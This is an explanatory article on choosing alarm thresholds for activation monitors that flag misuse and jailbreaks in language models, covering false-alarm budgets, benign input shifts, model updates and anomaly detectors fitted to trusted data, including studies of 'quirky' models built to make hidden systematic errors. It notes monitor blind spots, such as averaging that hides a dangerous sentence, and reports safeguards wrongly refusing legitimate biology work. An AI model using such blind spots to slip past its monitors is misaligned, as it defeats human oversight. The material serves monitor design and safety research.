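# Setting alarm thresholds for activation monitors when legitimate inputs change

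## How an activation monitor turns a score into an alarm

An activation monitor reads a language model's internal states while the model processes an input, reduces them to a score, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. AI companies use these monitors to catch people who want help with cyberattacks or who try to talk a model out of its safety training (jailbreaking). The operator can set an alarm to block a reply, pass the conversation to a slower and more accurate checker, or bring in a human reviewer.

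The threshold determines how many harmless requests the monitor interrupts and how many harmful ones it misses. Operators usually choose it once, using inputs they trust, and keep it even as users start sending different questions, subjects and formats. A threshold that looked right in testing can then interrupt several times as many legitimate users as the operator accepted.

### From activations to a score

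A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The smaller open models compute about 4,000 per token at each layer. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations, so a weighted sum of the activations can indicate whether, for example, a request is dangerous.

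Reading activations adds little computation because the model already produces them in order to reply, so the only addition is the monitor's own arithmetic (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes used about six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language models doing the same job with comparable accuracy. In a test closer to production, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) scored every token that a large model read or wrote (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). Output fell by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, although the monitor had an additional GPU. Separate text classifiers require more computation. Anthropic reports that its first generation raised computing costs by 23.7%,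 compared with about 1% for the two-stage system that replaced it.

The simplest monitor multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products for each token, and averages over the tokens:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, and w is the list of weights. A developer can also replace the average with the highest score of any single token, or with the highest average over a short run of tokens. Averaging can hide one dangerous sentence in a long document, while taking the maximum makes an alarm more likely as the input gets longer.

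The operator must also choose the alarm unit, that is, whether to count alarms per token, request, conversation or whole task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that operators bear the burden of false alarms per task, while researchers usually test monitors on individual rows of a data set. If an agent makes ten requests during one task, the monitor has ten opportunities to interrupt it.

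### Probes and anomaly detectors

Developers fit the score in one of two ways. One is to train a probe, a small and often linear classifier, on activations from examples labelled harmful or benign. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a linear probe, trained on 800 harmful and 800 benign prompts, against jailbreaks.

Developers fit an anomaly detector to normal inputs only, so it needs no harmful examples. Its score measures how much a new input differs from those normal inputs. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to features of the models' internal states on Alice's easy questions, without using any of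 Bob's errors. They scored each new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of that distribution, which allows for how much normal examples vary in each direction.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that monitors should be fitted without harmful examples because attackers keep inventing new attacks. But on all six models they tried, a supervised linear probe separated safe from unsafe inputs better than any of the anomaly detectors did. Anomaly detectors can also cause false alarms, because a high score means only that an input is unlike the examples used for fitting, and many harmless inputs are unlike them too.

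### Reference set and calibration set

Two collections of data go into a monitor, and it is easy to confuse them. The reference set consists of the trusted examples that developers use to fit the score; for a probe, they add labelled harmful examples. The calibration set consists of separate benign examples that they use to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues write the relation in one line:

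τ = Q₁₋α { s(x; R) : x in C }

R is the reference data, C the calibration set, s the score, and α the false-alarm budget, which is the share of benign inputs that the operator allows to trigger an alarm. Under the formula, the operator scores every example in C and sets the threshold τ to the 1 − α quantile of those scores.

Suppose ten benign calibration requests receive these made-up scores: 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.9, 3.5 and 4.7. With a budget of 10%, the operator needs the 0.9 quantile, the value with nine tenths of the scores at or below it, which is the ninth score, 3.5. Only the request that scored 4.7 would have raised an alarm. A budget of 20% would lower the threshold to 2.9. Ten scores are too few for a budget of 1%. The rule returns the top score, 4.7, and the operator cannot tell from these scores how often benign requests exceed it.

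Using the threshold on new traffic relies on the assumption that calibration inputs and new benign inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint distribution. When this assumption holds, conformal methods can guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate with a slightly corrected version of the threshold rule. Most problems in practice arise because the assumption fails.

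The two sets need to be separate because fitting tends to push the scores of the fitted examples towards the benign end, so a threshold set on them comes out too low. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of probes that catch AI agents leaking information, reports that a threshold set on the training episodes did not transfer and that the operator must use held-out episodes. Different examples may still not be enough if they come from the same source as the fitted ones. Tehabsim and colleagues drew prompts for both sets from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and removed the overlap, but Dolly prompts still scored lower than prompts from real users, which lowered the threshold.

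Changing the reference data can also change what a monitor detects, even when the operator resets the threshold by the same rule. One detector in that study, MTK, compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 benign and malicious prompts. When the researchers replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with imitations of a particular attack on the model Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

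### Counting errors at one threshold

Once the threshold is in place, every input falls into one of four groups. These counts are invented:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign requests | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that raise an alarm, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that raise an alarm, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. The two rates together form the operating point. If the operator budgeted for a 1% false-positive rate, the realised false-positive rate, measured on the inputs the monitor receives in use, is twice the budget.

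Research papers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing scores but a poor guide to what a deployed monitor will do.

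A monitor that scores 5% of benign requests above every harmful request and the other 95% below every harmful request has an AUROC of 0.95. With a false-positive limit of 4%, it detects nothing, because the threshold has to sit among those top benign scores. Raising the limit to 5% allows it to detect everything. Real detectors come close to this. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, Tehabsim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.942 for MTK, but a detection rate of only 11.4% at a realised false-positive rate of 5.4%. Detection reached 100% when the false-positive rate rose to 7.6%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, and on the test data it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate.

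### How harmless inputs change

A benign shift is a change in legitimate inputs with no rise in harmful ones. Suppose the next ten harmless requests are harder, and their scores are the ten above plus 1.0 each. Three of them (3.9, 4.5 and 5.7) now exceed the threshold of 3.5, so the realised false-positive rate rises from 10% to 30%.

Anomaly detection researchers have built greater difficulty into their tests more deliberately than any other shift. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fitted detectors to questions from the easiest quarter of each data set and tested them on the hardest quarter. In an addition task, greater difficulty can simply mean larger numbers, but it can also come with other changes. In one set of science questions, the right answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy items and "false" for more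 than 99% of the hard ones, an imbalance the researchers had not intended.

A new domain or language changes the vocabulary. A monitor calibrated on English small talk may have to score Portuguese contracts. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that read text rather than activations, tests for this with 250 benign examples each from medicine, law, finance and programming. Ordinary chat can also be a new domain if the calibration prompts were tidier than what users write. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false-positive budget on 200 Dolly prompts, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the model. They estimate that chance variation in a calibration set this small would explain rates up to about 9%.

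Long inputs can cause false alarms because of how a monitor combines token scores. Kramár and colleagues padded harmless coding requests with whole code repositories, bringing them to more than 900,000 tokens on average. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 1.12% of short benign prompts and 82.14% of the padded ones. A probe that averaged over tokens flagged only 0.5% of the padded prompts, but it also missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long inputs.

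Wording and formatting can affect whether a monitor fires even when the substance of a request stays the same. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, at a threshold where monitors flagged about 1% of plain harmless prompts, a probe flagged 35% of reworded harmless prompts, while the model itself refused only 4.5% of them. Many models receive the current date in hidden text ahead of the user's message, and Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found in *The Date You Didn't Set* that this date alone can determine whether an activation monitor fires.

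### When the model changes instead

A model update changes the scores even when the inputs stay the same. The operator may compress the model to save memory (quantisation) or train it further on new data (fine-tuning), while the monitor remains fitted to the old activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that quantisation rarely harmed a frozen probe. Fine-tuning often did, lowering AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

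A stable AUROC does not show that a threshold still works. If a model update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same, but more benign inputs can cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the prompts fixed and changed the underlying model. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. After a model update, an operator can run stored benign prompts through the new model and count the alarms. This check is less useful when users have started making different kinds of requests.

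### Trusted examples and unlabelled traffic

In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner writes that a developer typically has a set of trusted inputs and perhaps some untrusted ones that nobody has labelled as normal or anomalous. If the untrusted inputs were labelled, the problem would become ordinary supervised learning. Operators of probes are somewhat better off because they have labelled examples of known attacks, but they have no examples of attacks that haven't been invented yet.

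The trusted inputs are also likely to differ from legitimate traffic, often because of what makes them trustworthy. People can verify answers to easy questions, so the reference set contains mostly easy questions. Mallen and colleagues reported AUROC partly to avoid choosing a threshold. They warned in a footnote that choosing one could be difficult when a detector fitted to easy, truthful examples should also pass hard, truthful ones.

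An operator who sees alarms rise from 1% to 5% of requests cannot tell from the increase alone whether legitimate users have changed their habits or an attack has begun. Raising the threshold is sensible if users' habits have changed, but during an attack it lets more malicious requests through.

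## Deciding how many false alarms are affordable

The operator has to choose the false-alarm budget α before computing any threshold, because the threshold formula depends on it. Research papers mostly report results at 1%, 5% or 10%, but even 1% may produce more false alarms than a service with a lot of traffic can handle.

### Base rates

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor detects 80% of the harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator receives 8 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. Cutting the rate to 0.05% leaves about 500 false alarms for the same 8 true ones, so about one alarm in 64 is real. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0008% for half of all alarms to be real.

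The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone, without considering how rare harmful cases are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out the consequences for computer security, using the example of a small network with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. If a detector flagged all 20 intrusion records and one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one harmless record in 1,000, the share would drop to about 2%. The detection rate has much less effect. At the lower false-alarm rate, a detector that flagged only 70% of the intrusion records would still be right in 58% of its alarms.

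Test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful examples than real traffic, so the same error rates produce a larger share of correct alarms in testing than in use. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents that go rogue, a language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of normal ones. Since 8.1% of the test set was rogue, 60% of the alarms were correct. If only 10 cases per million were harmful, the same rates would give one correct alarm in about 5,900.

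*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines the false-alarm limit as a share of benign traffic. The operator can then set the threshold using only benign scores, and the false-positive rate doesn't depend on how common misuse is. Some researchers instead limit the share of all traffic that reviewers can audit, for example 2% of an agent's runs. When misuse is rare, the two limits are nearly the same because almost all alarms are false.

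Some monitors cannot meet a low limit on false alarms. If 3% of benign inputs tie for the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 3% of benign inputs.

### Reviewer hours

These figures are based on three minutes of review per alarm and an eight-hour working day, though review times vary. The last two rows show the review workload after a benign shift in inputs triples the false-positive rate.

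| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Review hours per day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 | 62.5 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 25 | 3.1 |
| 3% (1% tripled) | 30,000 | 1,500 | 187.5 |
| 0.15% (0.05% tripled) | 1,500 | 75 | 9.4 |

An operator can also run the calculation backwards. With H hours of review a day, m minutes per alarm and N benign exchanges, the highest affordable rate is

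α = 60H / (mN)

Four full-time reviewers provide 32 hours, enough to review 640 alarms, or 0.064% of a million exchanges. Aiming for that rate leaves no room for false alarms to rise when legitimate inputs change, and Tehabsim and colleagues' detector flagged real users at two to five times its target rate. To stay within 640 alarms if the rate tripled, the operator would have to aim for about 0.02% and miss more attacks until then.

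Even reviewers with enough time may not review alarms carefully. Axelsson assumed that security staff would tolerate at most one false alarm for every true one, and thought even this was optimistic. Studies of people running power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would have lost faith in the alarm at that rate. Attackers can exploit this distrust, and Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should strike during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

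This evidence is indirect, since Axelsson knew of no experiments on computer security staff. A 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, still names low base rates as a main cause of alert fatigue and recommends tracking the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. An operator could also add known harmful exchanges to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

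### Users wrongly refused

If an alarm blocks the reply, a false alarm leaves a legitimate user without an answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to rate a series of 18 replies from an AI system. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate than the correct ones. An explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. The system said it was unable to answer, and any explanation concerned missing or conflicting information, so people may react differently when a system wrongly treats them as dangerous.

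*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studied refusals by safety guardrails. Participants reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to replies that complied in part. The type of reply also influenced what participants thought the model should do far more than the user's intent did. The harm from false alarms therefore depends on how the reply is worded as well as on how many people receive it.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

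If the operator can put a price on both kinds of error, the expected cost per exchange is

cost = π(1 − d) · C_miss + (1 − π)f · C_false

Here π is the prevalence of harmful exchanges, d the detection rate, f the false-positive rate, C_miss the cost of a missed harmful exchange and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Without a monitor, the cost would be π · C_miss. Leaving aside its running costs, the monitor is worth having if f is below

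f* = π/(1 − π) · d · C_miss/C_false

In the example with a million exchanges, a false-positive rate of 1% is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 1,250 times as much as a false alarm. At a rate of 0.05%, the minimum ratio is about 63. If a false alarm costs $2 of a reviewer's time, a miss would have to cost at least $2,500 at the 1% rate, or $125 at the 0.05% rate.

The operator should compare each looser threshold with the stricter one before it, as well as with having no monitor. The example kept detection at 80% for simplicity, but a looser threshold normally catches more. Suppose that loosening the threshold raised the false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 1% and detection from 60% to 80%. The operator would catch two more harmful exchanges a day and get about 9,500 more false alarms, or about 4,750 for each extra catch.

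C_miss is difficult to estimate. Most harmful exchanges probably lead to nothing, because the user gives up or could have found the information elsewhere, but a few might contribute to a disaster. The average harm per miss depends almost entirely on those few, and too few cases are known to estimate it. Prevalence is also uncertain, because misses raise no alarms to count. Gao sets out a similar cost-benefit calculation, along with an alternative that doesn't require C_miss, which is to fix α and then find the threshold that detects the most harmful exchanges without exceeding it. An operator can base α on reviewer hours and the number of users interrupted, both of which can be counted.

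In robotics, it is easier to measure what alarms save and waste, and the tolerable false-alarm rates turn out to be low. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that stop a simulated robot arm and restart its task when it seems to be failing. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for some time. It caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so each catch saved the equivalent of about 0.09 restarts. Each false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 restarts, because it threw away an attempt that would have succeeded. With 13.7% of attempts failing, the monitor would break even at a false-positive rate of 1.01%. The threshold was set for a rate of 5%, but the actual rate was 7.25%, and using the monitor was worse than never intervening.

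Even for a detector that spotted every failure at the first step, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would have been about 3%. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on the test data.

### The alarm unit and longer tasks

The budgets above are for alarms per exchange. If an alarm stops a whole task, the operator needs a budget per task, which is harder to meet.

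Suppose a harmless task gives the monitor n independent chances to raise an alarm, each with probability p. The task avoids all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao calculates that a rate of 5% per step becomes 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Solving for p gives the rate per step that a budget α per task allows:

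p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

A budget of 1% over 50 steps allows about 0.02% per step.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If the task is about toxicology, for example, the monitor may flag every step. If each of n steps has a false alarm rate of p, the rate per task is at least p and at most np (or 100%, if np is higher), however the steps are related. It equals p when the same tasks set off the alarm at every step, and np when no task sets it off more than once. With ten steps at 5% each, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

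Dividing the budget by the number of steps always keeps the task within budget, and for 1% over 50 steps the limit per step is again 0.02%. But if alarms cluster heavily in a few tasks, the realised rate per task may be far below 1%, and the operator gives up detection unnecessarily. *E-valuator* (2025) avoids this by recording the highest score that each calibration run of an agent reaches at any step and setting the threshold on these maxima, which already reflect how the steps depend on each other.

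Longer tasks are more likely to cause a false alarm, even if no single request looks more suspicious. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of causing one, about 1% of ten-request tasks will have a false alarm, compared with 4.9% of fifty-request tasks and 18% of 200-request tasks. Users who start giving an agent longer tasks will therefore see more of them interrupted, and a threshold set on the maxima of short tasks will be too low. Each interruption may also do more harm, since blocking step 180 wastes more work than blocking step two.

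### Averaging over windows of tokens

The same compounding happens within a single reply when a monitor checks every token as the model writes it. A reply of 3,000 tokens has 3,000 chances for a token's score to cross the threshold. Averaging scores over a short window makes it less likely that one high-scoring token will trigger an alarm. If one token in a 16-token window scores 8 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.5.

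He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, used such windows in probes that detect requests about biological and chemical weapons. Scientists with harmless questions use many of the same words as people planning an attack. An earlier probe, SWiM, already averaged over 16 tokens, but its training gave most weight to the highest-scoring windows, so a few alarming terms could still decide the result. He, Sel and colleagues instead trained their probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows and added a penalty when scores in harmless conversations varied sharply between passages.

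At a 1% false-positive rate, the new probe's detection rate was 35.55 percentage points higher than that of strong earlier probes. Requiring eight high-scoring windows worked better than requiring four or sixteen. Neighbouring windows overlap, so all eight may contain the same word, which makes the requirement weaker than it sounds.

Both SWiM and the new probe use 16-token windows, so comparing them doesn't show how much averaging helps, but a separate test does. In use, the probes blend each new window score with a running average of earlier ones, giving the new score a weight of 0.1. When the researchers raised this weight in steps to 0.7, so that earlier scores counted for less, both probes got steadily worse. Averaging over an entire input is too much, though, as Kramár and colleagues' results on long inputs showed.

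He and colleagues set the 1% rate on the benign test examples, so their result measures how well the scores separate the two classes, not whether a threshold chosen in advance would keep to that rate. They also wrote 448 plainly harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and translation requests, that contained the names of dangerous agents. All the probes ranked these less accurately than the ordinary test examples. Long technical conversations still caused false alarms, as did questions about strategy in a computer game about spreading a disease.

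### What an alarm sets off

An alarm that only triggers another check can be wrong far more often than one that blocks a reply. Operators take advantage of this with a two-stage cascade, in which a low-compute monitor checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. If the monitor flags a share f₁ of benign exchanges and the classifier also flags a share f₂ of those, the combined false-positive rate is f₁ × f₂.

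With a million exchanges a day and a first-stage false-alarm rate of 5%, the classifier receives about 50,000 benign exchanges. If it clears 99% of them, 500 reach the reviewers, the same number as from a single monitor with a 0.05% false-alarm rate. Detection rates also multiply, so if the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the classifier catches 84% of those, the two together catch about 80%. The operator has to measure the classifier's false-alarm rate, f₂, on exchanges that the first stage has flagged, because a classifier that is wrong about 1% of ordinary requests may be wrong much more often about requests that already look suspicious.

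In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, an alarm triggers a stronger model, which reviews the agent's recent steps and can suggest a correction or force a new plan, at most twice. The study used a false-alarm budget of 20%. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) compares two thresholds for a monitor that detects when a programming agent is stuck in a loop. The strict threshold caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms, which suits automatic resets. The looser one caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, which is good enough for alerting a person.

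In the robot tests, triggering a short recovery manoeuvre instead of a restart after an alarm also reduced the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, although no monitor became clearly better than never intervening.

Escalation still takes time and resources. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), the first stage passed 31.1% of 12,439 cases to a language model. This doubled the average cost of analysis and raised the average decision time from 0.11 to 6.6 seconds. The F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, rose by only 0.0041.

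Inputs that are blocked at the first stage don't get a closer look. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute et al., 2026) found that most refusals of biology tasks came from filters that providers apply before the model starts to reason. Models that were allowed to reason showed the potential to identify more of the real threats.

### Who gets the false alarms

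An operator can keep the average false-alarm rate within its limit while one group of users receives most of the false alarms. Suppose 2% of requests come from biologists, and the monitor flags 30% of their harmless requests but only 0.4% of everyone else's. The overall rate is just under 1%, yet biologists receive 60% of the false alarms. In one of Gao's tests, a text-based monitor flagged 2.67% of safe cases overall and 14.29% of those involving the messaging service Slack, although the Slack figure represents only two alarms.

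In tests of other safeguards, false alarms were similarly concentrated. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that wrongful refusals were consistently more common on 200 safe questions containing sensitive words than on 1,000 ordinary safe questions. In LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, four text classifiers each refused 11 to 22 of 40 legitimate biology tasks. They most often refused tasks that named a disease or a hazard, such as one involving a set of tools for studying the *Salmonella* genome.

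An operator can set a separate false-alarm limit for each group if it has enough benign examples from each to measure the rate. It can also change which topics the safeguard blocks. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company kept blocking work with both peaceful and harmful uses, including virology and toxicology, so legitimate researchers in those fields still face blocks.

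## Fitting an anomaly score to a narrow trusted set

After setting a false-alarm budget, the operator needs a score to apply it to. An anomaly detector can catch behaviour nobody has seen yet, but the normal examples used to fit it don't show which departures from them are dangerous. A hard question, an unfamiliar subject and an attack can all raise the score.

### Distance from normal examples

To fit the most common kind of detector, a developer runs the trusted inputs through the model, takes d measurements of each one (for example, its activations at one layer), and computes their averages and how they vary. The score of a new input is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

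D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of d measurements for the new input and μ the list of their averages over the trusted examples. Σ is the covariance matrix, a d × d table of how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. With two uncorrelated measurements, the formula reduces to

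D² = (x₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + (x₂ − μ₂)²/σ₂²

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two measurements among trusted examples. A given movement therefore counts for more in a direction where trusted examples hardly vary.

Suppose the first measurement tracks the difficulty of a question. The trusted questions are all about equally easy, so the first measurement has a variance of 0.01 on them, while the second has a variance of 1. If both measurements are normally distributed, 99% of easy questions have a squared distance below 9.2. If a harder but harmless question shifts the first measurement by 0.5, that shift adds 0.5²/0.01 = 25 to the squared distance. The same shift in the second measurement would add 0.25. If the harder questions vary around their own average as little as the easy ones do around theirs, about 98% of them exceed the 99% cut-off of 9.2.

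The shift scores high only because the trusted set was narrow. If the trusted questions had varied enough in difficulty to give a variance of 0.25, the same shift would have added 1 to the score.

Small shifts can also add up. With 100 independent measurements, trusted examples have an average squared distance of about 100, and 99% fall below 136. A new topic that moves every measurement by one standard deviation raises that average to about 200. No single measurement looks unusual, but nearly every question on the new topic scores above 136 and raises an alarm.

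The Mahalanobis distance treats normal examples as a single cloud around one centre. If they form several clusters, such as small talk and computer code, the centre may lie in the empty space between them. The local outlier factor avoids this problem by comparing a new input with its nearest trusted neighbours. It divides the typical density of trusted examples around those neighbours by the density around the new input. A value near 1 means the two densities are about the same. If the neighbours are five times as far from the input as they are from their own neighbours, the value is about 5. A harmless question on a new topic still scores high, because it has no close neighbours in the trusted set.

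The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, measured from the centre of a broader background collection. This cancels directions in which the trusted and background examples vary equally. The correction helps a great deal in image recognition. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods for recognising images that belong to none of the categories a classifier knows, a task called out-of-distribution detection. On the hardest unfamiliar images for its largest image set, ImageNet-1K, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, and the relative distance had 0.770.

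The correction would do little for the narrow trusted set in the example. If the difficulty of background questions had a variance of 0.25, the correction would only lower the score from 25 to 24. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version on their "quirky" models, which answer correctly for some names and make systematic errors for others. They found that it did worse than the plain distance, as Mallen and colleagues had found earlier.

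### More measurements than examples

If a layer has 4,096 activations and the trusted set has only 1,000 examples, those examples can vary in at most 999 directions, so the estimated variance in the other 3,097 is exactly zero. The covariance matrix has no inverse, and the distance formula, taken literally, would give an infinite distance to any input that differed even slightly from the trusted mean in one of those zero-variance directions.

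Shrinkage fixes this by blending the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λvI

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and λ sets the strength of the blend. In the two-measurement example, λ = 0.05 raises the variance of the first measurement from 0.01 to about 0.035, so the harmless shift adds 7.2 to the score instead of 25. The scores of easy questions also fall, which lowers the 99% cut-off to a little over 7. About 63% of the hard questions still exceed it, compared with 98% before. Shrinkage also makes an attack harder to detect if the attack moves the activations in the same direction as the harmless shift.

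Projection instead discards some directions, keeping either all those in which trusted examples vary or only the few in which they vary most. Keeping just the second measurement in the example would remove every false alarm caused by difficulty, but the detector would miss any anomaly that showed up only in the first. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, tested projection on the open model Mistral 7B. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the main directions lowered the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796. AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.754 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but rose from 0.568 to 0.673 on questions about whether one sentence implies another. A developer with no anomalous examples can't tell whether projection will improve or worsen detection.

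Mallen and colleagues avoided the problem by using far fewer measurements. They trained a small probe at each layer to predict the model's answer, then fitted the Mahalanobis distance to the probes' outputs, one number per layer.

### Looking for unusual mechanisms

The methods above look for unusual activations. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center, 2022) instead proposes looking for outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. In its example, a model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is still there. If a thief swaps it for a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. A mechanistic anomaly detector would find an explanation for the model's predictions on trusted cases, then test whether the same explanation holds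 for a new case.

Christiano distinguished mechanistic anomaly detection from searching for outliers among inputs. It looks for abnormal processing, which can occur on an ordinary input and be absent on a strange one. For example, a hard sum counts as normal if the model solves it by the method it uses for easy sums. In principle, a mechanistic detector could therefore ignore the harmless shifts that cause false alarms in a distance-based score.

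But the proposal can produce false alarms of its own. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and the AI system then stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set. The detector may score the defence as just as anomalous as tampering with the camera. Christiano considered such false alarms more serious than those on familiar inputs.

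One remedy would be to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both readings, whether or not anyone tried to steal it. A thief, however, has to fake each reading separately. ARC had mostly postponed work on this idea until it had a working definition of an explanation. Experimenters also lack a definition, so most of them still measure activations, which can change with the difficulty of a question as well as with how the model answers it.

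### Fitting on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Mallen and colleagues built the quirky models partly to test detectors under a change in difficulty. They wrote twelve sets of binary questions and fine-tuned eight language models on each set, making 96 models. Each set has its own plausible but faulty rule for Bob's answers. In the addition set, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so 12 + 14 comes to 36.

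The measure of difficulty depends on the task. For sums it is the size of the smaller number, and for questions about cities it is population, with small cities counting as harder. The researchers fitted the detector to the easiest quarter of the questions with "Alice" in the prompt, then measured how well it separated Bob's hardest quarter from Alice's. Average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. AUROC was close to 1 for most tasks but only 0.72 to 0.83 for SciQ, a set of science questions.

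These results may overstate how well the detectors work, since a detector could get a perfect score just by checking whether "Alice" was in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for the accurate character and 16 for the faulty one. The trusted examples contained four of the accurate character's names, and the test examples contained the twelve other names for each character. A normal test question thus differed from the trusted ones in two harmless ways, difficulty and name. On Mistral, adding names made detection no better, and often much worse, in every task except modular addition (where the sum wraps round, as on a clock).

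They then compared many combinations of measurements and scores on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors measured activations directly. Attribution features estimate how much altering individual attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, would change the answer. Probe-shift features estimate how much such alterations would distort the output of a probe that predicts the model's answer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. The table gives mean AUROC across tasks.

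| Measurement and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Autoencoder features never active on trusted data, counted | – | 0.737 |
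| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.642 | – |
| Change in the answer when the prompt is rephrased | 0.506 | – |

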